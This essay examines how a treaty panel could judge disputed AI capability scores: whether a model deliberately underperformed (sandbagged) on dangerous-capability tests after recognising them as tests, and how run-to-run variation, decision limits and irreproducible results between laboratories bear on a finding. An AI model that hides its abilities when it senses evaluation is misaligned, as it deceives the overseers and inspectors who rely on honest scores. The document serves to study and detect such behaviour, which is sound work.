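Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure than the one behind the 96% figure. In 43% of transcripts, it found internal signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A panel would need such an estimate for the disputed capability test.

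### What a panel can ask for

The easiest check is to read what the model wrote while it worked. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another Claude model look for signs of sandbagging or refusal. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* objects that this check relies on a model admitting in writing that it is hiding something. Anthropic replies that a model would be unlikely to sandbag across many tests without ever mentioning it.

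That reply is weaker now than when Opus 4.6 came out. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Deciding to fail a question probably takes less thought than that. If the model admits in the transcripts to holding back, that would still be strong evidence, but the lack of an admission should count for little.

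The panel can also ask for scores from several checkpoints. Suppose the model scored 38% early in training, 47% later and 31% at the end, while its programming scores rose throughout. The developer should then explain why the score fell. Refusal training could be an innocent cause, and testing a helpful-only version of the final model would help to check this. Earlier checkpoints may also be less likely to recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Steadily low scores would be less informative, because the model could have been holding back since the first checkpoint.

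A training-based check is the strongest of these options if the panel can access the weights. The laboratory should fine-tune the model on a few correct demonstrations of the disputed skill, again with other models for comparison. A 10-point gain would prove little, since harmless models gained that much in the 2025 exercise. But if the model gained 30 points and no comparison model gained more than eight, the difference would be hard to explain unless the model had been holding back.

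Finally, the panel can compare the test with ordinary use, as researchers did when they exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. It can search records of the model's real work for jobs that resemble the test tasks. If the developer's security staff regularly use the model to find flaws harder than those it missed in the test, the 31% score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. The panel should choose the sample of records itself, under confidentiality rules, because a developer could otherwise leave out records that show the model doing better than it did in the test. The comparison will often be incomplete, since few legitimate users ask a model to attack a whole network.

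Laboratories can also measure how recognisable the test is by mixing its transcripts with real ones and asking the disputed model to tell them apart, as Li and colleagues did. The real transcripts should come from the same family of models, because which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. If the disputed model does no better than chance, the argument that it recognised the test becomes much weaker.

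### When "not determined" is the right finding

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, has already declined to treat a clean result as reassuring. In January 2026 it examined two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card passage that reports these results. Apollo was testing alignment, but a panel could use the same kind of finding when judging a capability.

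The panel should not disregard a low score merely because the model can recognise tests. Most leading models can, so their low scores would never count, and the developer of a harmless model could never clear it. The panel should have a specific reason for doubt that the available checks can't resolve, such as an unexplained fall in scores between checkpoints or better performance in real work. It should also consider how far the score is from the limit. If the limit is 40% and a model scores 3%, then 7% after careful training on the skill, the panel can reasonably find that the model is below the limit.

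The invented model, which scored 31%, is a harder case. Suppose training raises its score to 48%, but the attacker named in the treaty could not get the weights needed for that training. The panel then can't simply count the new score. If the same training raised one comparison model's score by 4 points and another's by 15, the disputed model's 17-point gain could be hidden skill or ordinary learning, and "not determined" would be an accurate finding. That finding would also be right if the model showed signs of holding back and nobody could write a correct demonstration of the skill.

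Cases where a model may be holding back could become more common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors would want proof that a test is reliable even against sandbagging, but warns that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

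A panel that finds "not determined" should identify the missing evidence and who could supply it. If the developer's state refused access to the weights, the panel should say so openly, and the treaty should not let that state benefit from the refusal. Otherwise, a state that expected an unfavourable result from the training-based check would have a reason to block it.

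## When is a score clearly above the threshold?

Suppose the two sides in the invented case now agree that the challenger tested the right weights, that its effort matched what the attacker named in the treaty could manage, and that the model was not holding back. The 46% score is still an estimate, because another run or a different set of tasks would have given a slightly different number. The panel has to decide whether 46% is far enough above the 40% threshold that luck is an unlikely explanation.

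A six-point margin can be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same test. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up existing software, the agent Hy4-Preview attempted every task three times and scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Under a 40% limit, a laboratory that ran the test once could have found the agent above the limit or well below it.

### Variation between runs

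A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 programming tasks, using two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

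Laboratories can't remove this variation by turning off the randomness. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely piece of text, but rounding differences in parallel computing still change some choices. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can also change the ability being tested. With one scaffold, a model in the 60,000-attempt study averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

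The variation comes entirely from tasks that a model solves on some attempts but not others, and the share of such tasks differs widely. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 coding scenarios. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough breakdown for GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. The last row shows the pattern assumed for the challenger's result.

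| Model and tasks | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| GLM-5.1, coding scenarios | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| GPT-5, longer software tasks | about a third | about a third | about a third |
| Invented case | 30% | 32% | 38% |

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless repetition would give. If only the runs vary, it is

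standard error (runs) = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n² × K) ),

where pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs. Suppose the model in the invented case always solves 30 tasks, solves 32 half the time and never solves 38. Its average is 30 + 16, or 46%. The 68 predictable tasks add nothing to the sum, and each of the other 32 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes 8 in total. Over five runs the standard error is √(8 / (100² × 5)), or about 1.3 points. For a single run it would be 2.8 points.

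A panel can roughly estimate how much a score varies between runs by running the test twice. If the model passes a task with probability p, the chance that the task's result changes between the two runs is 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that change estimates the average p(1 − p). For *WatchPoint*, this estimate is 0.0575. The standard error of one run is therefore 0.8 points across all 980 tasks, but about 5.4 points for a typical project of around 20 tasks. One project's score went from 0% to 25% without any change to the model.

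The panel should measure this variation on the disputed model and test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the 2.2-to-6.0-point range applies only to one kind of task, model and set-up.

### The choice of tasks

Repeating the same 100 tasks can't show how the model would have done on another 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. The skill that matters is the average score on that larger set. The standard error then has to cover both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs:

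standard error (tasks and runs) = √( (V + R/K) / n ).

V is the variance of the tasks' success rates, which measures how much they differ. R is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), as before. In the invented case, V is 0.30 × 1² + 0.32 × 0.5² − 0.46², or about 0.168. R is 0.08, and dividing it by five runs gives 0.016. The standard error is √((0.168 + 0.016) / 100), or about 4.3 points, more than three times the standard error from runs alone.

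Extra runs barely help here, because more than nine-tenths of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 4.1 points. Extra runs help more in Miller's example, where the model's chance of solving a task ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Two runs per task instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. To reduce it further, a laboratory has to add tasks.

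Neither formula covers differences between laboratories, which only a repeat by another laboratory would reveal.

### The decision limit

The decision limit is the score a model must exceed before the panel declares the threshold crossed. It adds an allowance for measurement error:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × standard error.

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve that measurement errors usually follow. If the model's true score were exactly 40%, its measured score would exceed the limit by luck 5% of the time, and less often if its true score were lower. A treaty with a 1% error rate would use 2.326 instead.

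Anti-doping laboratories use the same method for substances that athletes may have in their bodies up to a certain level. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes how the World Anti-Doping Agency builds measurement uncertainty into its decision limits. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1.0 microgram per millilitre of urine, and the largest standard uncertainty that the rules allow is 0.10. Adding 1.645 times that uncertainty to the threshold gives about 1.16, and the published limit is 1.2. Athletes have challenged some of the agency's limits before sports tribunals, but the basic formula is simple enough to write into a treaty.

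In the invented case, the answer depends on what the treaty's 40% refers to:

| What the 40% refers to | Standard error | Decision limit | Finding for a score of 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score on these exact 100 tasks | 1.3 points | 42.1% | Crossed |
| A wider ability, sampled with 100 tasks | 4.3 points | 47.1% | Not shown to be crossed |
| A wider ability, sampled with 400 tasks | 2.1 points | 43.5% | Crossed |

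If the treaty names this exact test, only the variation between runs counts. A model with a true score of 40% would average 46% or more over five runs about one time in a million, so the panel can be confident that the model is above the threshold. If the treaty instead restricts the ability to break into well-defended systems, the choice of tasks also counts. The same model would then reach 46% about 8% of the time because the 100 tasks happened to suit it, which is more than the 5% the rule allows. The home state could therefore win without disputing any number in the challenger's report.

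"Not shown to be crossed" is a weaker statement than "below the threshold", and the panel should word its finding accordingly. It can say that the best estimate, 46%, is still above the threshold but that 100 tasks are too few to establish that the model crossed it.

The third row assumes that the model solves the same share of 400 tasks as it did of 100. The parties would need to agree on how to choose the 300 new tasks before anyone knew how the disputed model performed on them. Otherwise each side would propose the kind of task that helped its case.

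Under the hybrid rule, in which a test score creates a presumption about an ability, the panel would need both limits. A score above 42.1% on the agreed test would create the presumption. The home state could then argue that the 100 tasks were unrepresentative, but it would have to support this with results on other tasks.

### Which mistake is worse?

The gap between the threshold and the decision limit is called a guard band. It protects the accused party by making it unlikely that a model with a true score of 40% or less will exceed the limit by chance. It also means that more models above the threshold go undetected. With 100 tasks, a model whose true score is 46% would exceed the 47.1% limit in only about 40% of tests. With 400 tasks, the limit falls to 43.5%, and the same model would exceed it in about 87% of tests.

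Anti-doping bodies have good reason to accept that price. A false finding can end an athlete's career, while one undetected cheat does limited damage. An AI treaty might involve the opposite balance. Restricting a harmless model costs its developer money and time, but a missed model might shut down hospitals. If governments think the second mistake is much worse, they can put the guard band below the threshold and require the developer's state to show that the model is under it:

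clearance limit = threshold − 1.645 × standard error.

For the wider ability, a model with the challenger's pattern of results would then have to score below about 32.9% to be cleared. The home laboratory's 31% would just pass. It would pass even if it came from a single run, where the standard error would be about 4.6 points and the clearance limit 32.4%. The panel would still have to ask whether the home laboratory tried hard enough, because the standard error measures chance variation, not the effects of weak scaffolds or small budgets.

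However, reversing the guard band would flag many models whose true scores are below the threshold. A model with a true score of 35% would fail to be cleared more often than not. Rival states might also use the rule to harass each other's developers with challenges that are easy to bring, and states may leave a treaty that regularly restricts harmless models. Governments could require inexpensive precautions, such as tighter security, when a score is above the clearance limit, and ban a model only when its score is above the decision limit.

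In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the rate of progress, who has the burden of proof matters much more than the exact estimate, which people debated to two decimal places. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was roughly twice as fast, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.3 to 3. The estimate is almost exactly on the threshold, and the interval extends far to both sides. METR would therefore fail if it had to prove that progress had doubled, and Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that progress had not.

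A guard band above the threshold also gives the accused state a reason to keep the measurement imprecise. If the state can block extra tasks or limit the challenger to one run, the standard error will be larger and the limit higher. The anti-doping rules avoid part of this problem by fixing the allowance in advance from the largest uncertainty they permit. A treaty could do the same. If it allowed a standard error of at most 2.5 points, the limit would always be about 44.1%, and a laboratory with a less precise test would have to add tasks before its result counted. For a claim about the wider ability, the invented test would qualify with 400 tasks but not with 100.

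### Picking the best of many results

These calculations assume that the laboratory reports every run. Suppose a model's true score on the named test is 38%, and single runs vary by 2.8 points as in the invented case. A laboratory that ran the test 20 times and published only the best result would report about 43% on average. A developer could similarly understate the score by publishing only the worst result.

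The choice of run can matter even more on a single task. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who selected the runs could make either model look far better than the other.

Trying many scaffolds creates the same problem. Imagine that the challenger tests 20 scaffolds and that the model's true score is exactly 40% with every one of them. Each scaffold has a 5% chance of exceeding the decision limit by luck. The chance that at least one does is

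1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A rule designed to give a false alarm one time in twenty would then give one almost two times in three. False alarms also become more likely if a laboratory checks its average after every run and stops as soon as the average passes the limit.

Evaluators should still look for the best scaffold, as a determined attacker would. But the score is distorted if the laboratory measures it on the same runs it used to choose the scaffold. METR avoids this by choosing its scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then running it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. In a treaty case, the laboratory should also state beforehand how many runs it will score, and count all of them.

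If the challenger has already tested all 20 scaffolds on the scored tasks, the panel can raise the limit to compensate. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 gives 0.25% for each scaffold, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.81. The limit for the named test rises from 42.1% to about 43.6%, and the challenger's 46% still exceeds it. The panel can make this correction only if the challenger discloses how many scaffolds it tried.

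Laboratories sometimes have to discard or rescore runs. METR restarts runs when its computing infrastructure fails, and has several people review runs in which a model may have cheated. These practices are reasonable if the laboratory applies the same rule to successes and failures. Investigating only suspiciously high scores will lower the average, and repeating only failed runs will raise it.

The treaty's counting rule matters more when a model's results vary between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, an agent solved 39.6% of one group of 32 tasks on an average run, 56.3% at least once in three runs, and 21.9% in all three. The rule hardly matters for a more consistent model. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra solved 87.2% of the computer-use tasks on an average attempt and 88.0% at least once in five.

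### Few tasks and related tasks

The formulas can be misleading when there are very few tasks. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the estimate of every pᵢ is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly suggests perfect certainty. A model that solves 14% of such tasks on average would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty. A panel asked whether a model can break into hardened systems at all should not treat 20 failures as proof that it can't.

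A smaller problem is that five total scores, one from each run, are often too few to estimate the variation accurately, so statisticians replace 1.645 with 2.13. That would raise the limit on the named test from 42.1% to about 42.7%. The results for each task give a better estimate, because they contain much more information than five totals.

Related tasks can reduce the real size of a test much more. If ten hacking tasks involve the same piece of software, a model that understands the software may solve all ten, and one that doesn't may fail them all. They then provide little more evidence than one task. Miller's correction adds a term for tasks in the same group:

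corrected standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

SE is the uncorrected standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in the same group, and s̄ is the average score on the test. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the correction increases the standard error. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

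Suppose the treaty's 100 tasks fall into 20 groups of five, and scores within a group correlate at 0.3. The standard error for the wider ability then rises from 4.3 to about 6.4 points, which raises the decision limit from 47.1% to about 50.5%. Adding 300 variants of the same tasks would not lower the limit to 43.5%. The drafters need tasks that involve different software, networks and kinds of flaw, even if these cost more to write.

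### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon estimates show how large the uncertainty can be on a carefully built test. Like AISI, METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its task groups, individual tasks and runs, and recalculates the horizon each time.

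In January 2026, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and published old and new estimates for several models (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards.

| Model | Number of tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 170 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
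| GPT-5 | 228 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and less to new testing software. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) quoted the wide interval for Opus 4.5 and added "we mean those error bars", asking readers to take the ranges seriously.

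A score can be clearly above the threshold even when its interval is wide. If a treaty set the limit at four hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it, because the low end of its interval is 5.3 hours. Whether the high end is 20 hours or 66 would not change that finding. If the limit were eight hours, the panel could not declare the threshold crossed, even though the best estimate is 12. Drafters should therefore check that a test is precise near the limit they have chosen.

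The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours. Since May, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours with this set of tasks as unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that paying one programmer to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR might struggle to find people willing to spend that long.

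METR's published intervals omit some of the uncertainty because METR treats the human times as exact. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error could matter much more, and larger samples would not correct it. If METR had consistently recruited unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

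Equal steps on this scale may not mean equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. So a model can move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours. A treaty limit of ten minutes would be a poor choice because a slight change in ability or a little luck could move a model well past it.

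METR's newest work tries to extend the scale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report new results on skills relevant to AI research and warn in the full title that these are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

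Open-ended tasks bring the test closer to real research, but a computer can't simply check the answers. People have to grade them, and competent graders may disagree. If a treaty test included such tasks, its laboratories should have several people grade the same answers without knowing which model produced them. The panel should then include the disagreement between graders in the standard error, which would move the decision limit further from the threshold.

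## What if a second laboratory cannot reproduce the result?

A third laboratory now runs the challenger's test from the invented case. It uses the same weights, scaffold and budget, but averages 37% over five runs instead of 46%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each average has a standard error of 1.3 points, the difference has a standard error of √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points, and the 9-point gap is about five times that. The panel needs to find out what differed between the laboratories before it relies on either number.

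Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again with the same staff, equipment and procedure. It is reproducible if another laboratory gets it with its own staff and equipment. A laboratory with a fault in its software can repeat a wrong score indefinitely. The total variation has two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L².

Here s_r is the typical variation between runs in one laboratory, s_L is the variation between laboratories, and s_R is the variation to expect when a different laboratory does a single run. If s_r is 2.8 points and s_L is 4, s_R is about 4.9. Averaging five runs at one laboratory reduces the variation only to 4.2, because all five depend on that laboratory's software and habits. Averaging five runs at each of three laboratories would reduce it to 2.4.

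Averaging the 46% and the 37% to settle the dispute would still be a mistake. Many faults can only lower a score, such as a target computer that crashes or a scaffold that loses the model's notes. If the challenger's test worked and the third laboratory's did not, the average of 41.5% is not a useful measurement.

### Common causes of a gap

| Cause | Example in a hacking test | How to check |
|---|---|---|
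| Test software | One scaffold deletes the model's earlier reasoning | Run both scaffolds on the same tasks |
| Grading rules | One laboratory accepts a crashed program, while the other requires full control of the machine | Have each laboratory grade the other's transcripts |
| Time limits | Slower servers leave the model less time to work | Count the tasks that ended at the limit |
| Hardware faults | The target machine runs out of memory | Repeat those tasks on a fresh machine |
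| Tool access | Only one laboratory allows web searches | Compare the logs of tool use |
| Model access | The public interface adds safety filters or stops responding | Compare refusals and errors |

Even a careful laboratory can fail to reproduce a result because it lacks reliable access to the model. ARC Prize, whose puzzles revealed the differences between versions of o3, sometimes leaves out a reasoning setting because the provider's interface keeps timing out, which happens more often at higher settings. Its policy is to disclose and explain each omission.

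Sometimes the public can't get the tested configuration. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed its published ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so a laboratory that tested the commercial product could have failed to reproduce it without making any mistakes.

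### Two well-known gaps

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and that OpenAI's score might have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested.

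OpenAI's original results included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, so neither score refuted the other. But under a treaty limit of 20%, the gap would have caused a serious dispute. FrontierMath is no longer much use for separating the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

The ARC-AGI-3 gap is easier to explain because the testers published much more. This test puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff read the model's attempts and noticed that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out each game repeatedly. The software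 also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

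Both sides had a good argument, and ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also attributes the perfect score to the adapted set-up.

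If a treaty set a limit of 80% on this test, the adapted score should usually count. The Next Web notes that the adapted set-up uses documented features available to any developer, so an attacker could use them too. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, as long as nobody mixes scores from the two. When OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% in the adapted set-up with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%.

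### Joint tests by government institutes

In November 2024, government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held the network's first joint exercise in testing the same model. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the tests, which covered the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its use of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a supplied text.

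In a later exercise led by Singapore, participants tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both an AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers. The safeguards varied between languages, but so did the reliability of the grading, which made the results harder to compare. The network recommended translations that suit the local culture, more thorough testing of the AI grader's instructions, and clearer guidance for the human reviewers. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, including their hacking skills. Participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on the scores.

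These institutes were cooperating, and none of them stood to lose if a model scored high. China did not take part. In a treaty dispute, each side would want a different score, and one of them would control the weights. Rival laboratories could still prepare in the same way by testing an old open-weight model together every year. They would then have an estimate of s_L, the variation between laboratories, before a dispute gave anyone a reason to contest it.

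### Finding the cause

The easiest step is for the two laboratories to exchange transcripts and grade each other's, which requires no new runs. If the third laboratory's grader scores the challenger's transcripts at 43% instead of 46%, differences in grading explain about three points of the nine-point gap.

The laboratories should compare their results task by task. If nine tasks succeed every time at one laboratory and never at the other, something in those tasks is probably broken. If the success rate is slightly lower on thirty tasks, a shorter time limit or a weaker scaffold is a more likely cause.

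Transcripts can suggest explanations but can't confirm them. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts and then published their analysis tools. OpenAI says this work inspired its own reading of Sol's attempts. OpenAI's staff also thought at first that the model looked unintelligent, but they came to blame the software for much of the confusion and tested that explanation by changing the settings.

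A panel can do the same by swapping one component at a time. OpenAI published a single score for its two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise to 38.3%. OpenAI also changed the length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. It considers these nearly equal because most of the text is game grids, where each character is one token. A panel should check that assumption with one more run.

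The order of the swaps can change the answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both set-ups at several reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Gain from the adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Gain from more reasoning | 27.5 points | 1.9 points | |

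Suppose one laboratory used the standard set-up with no reasoning and another used the adapted set-up with maximum reasoning. An investigator would attribute 27.5 points of the gap to reasoning if they changed the reasoning setting first, but only 1.9 points if they changed the set-up first. Both calculations are correct, because extra reasoning helps much less with the adapted set-up, which lets the model remember what it has already worked out.

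The panel should therefore make each swap in both directions, putting the challenger's component into the third laboratory's set-up and the third laboratory's component into the challenger's. With five components, this takes 12 set-ups (ten mixed and the two originals), while testing every possible combination would take 32. If swapping a component changes the result in one direction but not the other, the panel should report that instead of assigning the component a fixed share of the gap.

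Some evidence may stay hidden even from a cooperative tester. In the adapted set-up, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one step to the next. A treaty panel would need the developer to share those records confidentially, because they could contain hints or leaked answers.

### A blinded repeat by a referee laboratory

If the laboratories still disagree, a referee laboratory that both sides trust can repeat the test. Each side submits a complete package of its code, settings and grading rules. A clerk removes the names and labels the packages A and B, so the staff who run and grade them do not know which one produced the 46%. The referee also runs both packages on an older model with a well-known score. If package B gives that model a score far below the known one, the package is probably at fault.

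If the challenger's package scores 46% again at the referee laboratory, the third laboratory probably set something up incorrectly. If it scores 37%, the challenger's original result depended on something missing from the package, and the challenger should have one chance to identify it. Blinding will be imperfect, since experienced staff may recognise a rival's coding style, but it still makes it harder for them to look for faults only in the result they dislike.

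ARC Prize's rules for checking outside submissions are a useful template. Its staff audit the code, replace the public tasks with hidden ones and start the whole test with one click. ARC Prize may reject a submission that needs manual troubleshooting. Its staff and board members must disclose any interest in a company it tests and stay out of decisions about that company. Sponsors can't delay publication.

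Other parts of ARC Prize's practice may be acceptable for a leaderboard but would be too loose for a treaty. It uses a single run and does not average scores. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but its published GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. A state that lost a treaty case would certainly cite such a departure from the rules, so a referee should publish any exception before the run.

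The hidden tasks also need protection. ARC Prize sends its tasks to the companies' servers under agreements not to keep the data, and it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Rival states will probably not trust such agreements. The referee could instead run a sealed copy of the weights on its own hardware, or bring the tasks to a secure room at the developer's site and delete them afterwards.

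### When one success outweighs several failures

If the treaty restricts models that can break into a certain kind of system, one real break-in shows that the ability exists. Failures elsewhere show only that those attempts did not work. The panel can express this with a standard rule for updating a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model is able / chance if it is not).

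Suppose a model with the capability succeeds in one try out of ten. One laboratory reports a success, while five others try once each and fail. If the model has the capability, the chance of this pattern is 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.059. If it doesn't, the five failures are certain and the reported success must be false. If false successes get past the panel's checks only one time in 1,000, the evidence multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 59. The success alone would have multiplied those odds by 100, so the five failures make little difference.

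The quality of the checks matters much more. If the checks let false successes through one time in ten, the same evidence multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.59, so the panel should become slightly less confident that it does.

Leaked answers are the most familiar explanation for a failed reproduction. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether that had affected o3's score, although access alone does not prove that it did. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of about 99% on public games for Schema, a scaffold running on two Claude models. ARC Prize had not verified the result. A scaffold's designers can tune it to games they have seen, even if the model has not memorised them. ARC Prize checks for this by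 running a submission on hidden games, and accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if the public and hidden results are within 15 points of each other.

The Schema result also shows why a panel must ask which model or system achieved a score. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used the stronger Fable 5 to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. The 99% therefore belongs to the combined system and doesn't show what either model could do alone. The team got 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a higher reasoning setting for the replays. That result is better evidence of what a single model can do, though it has the same weakness of relying on public games.

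Grading errors can cause a failure to be recorded as a success. For example, a model might find a password that the test's designers left on the machine by mistake, and the grading program would record a successful attack. The panel should replay the attack on a fresh copy of the machine with the password removed. This is often quick for a hacking task, because the panel only has to check whether the attack still works.

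Human help can be harder to see, because an operator may restart the model at a good moment, choose between its plans or answer a question. The panel should have a log of everything the model received, and in an important case it can ask for the model to repeat the success in front of witnesses from both sides. If the model succeeds only when one particular expert operates it, the finding should describe what the expert and the model can do together.

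One success also can't establish that an average exceeds 40%, because the average depends on all the planned runs. The challenger can still show that each task it counted was really solved. If it can, the third laboratory probably got 37% because its set-up brought out less of the model's ability.

### The access that a second laboratory needs

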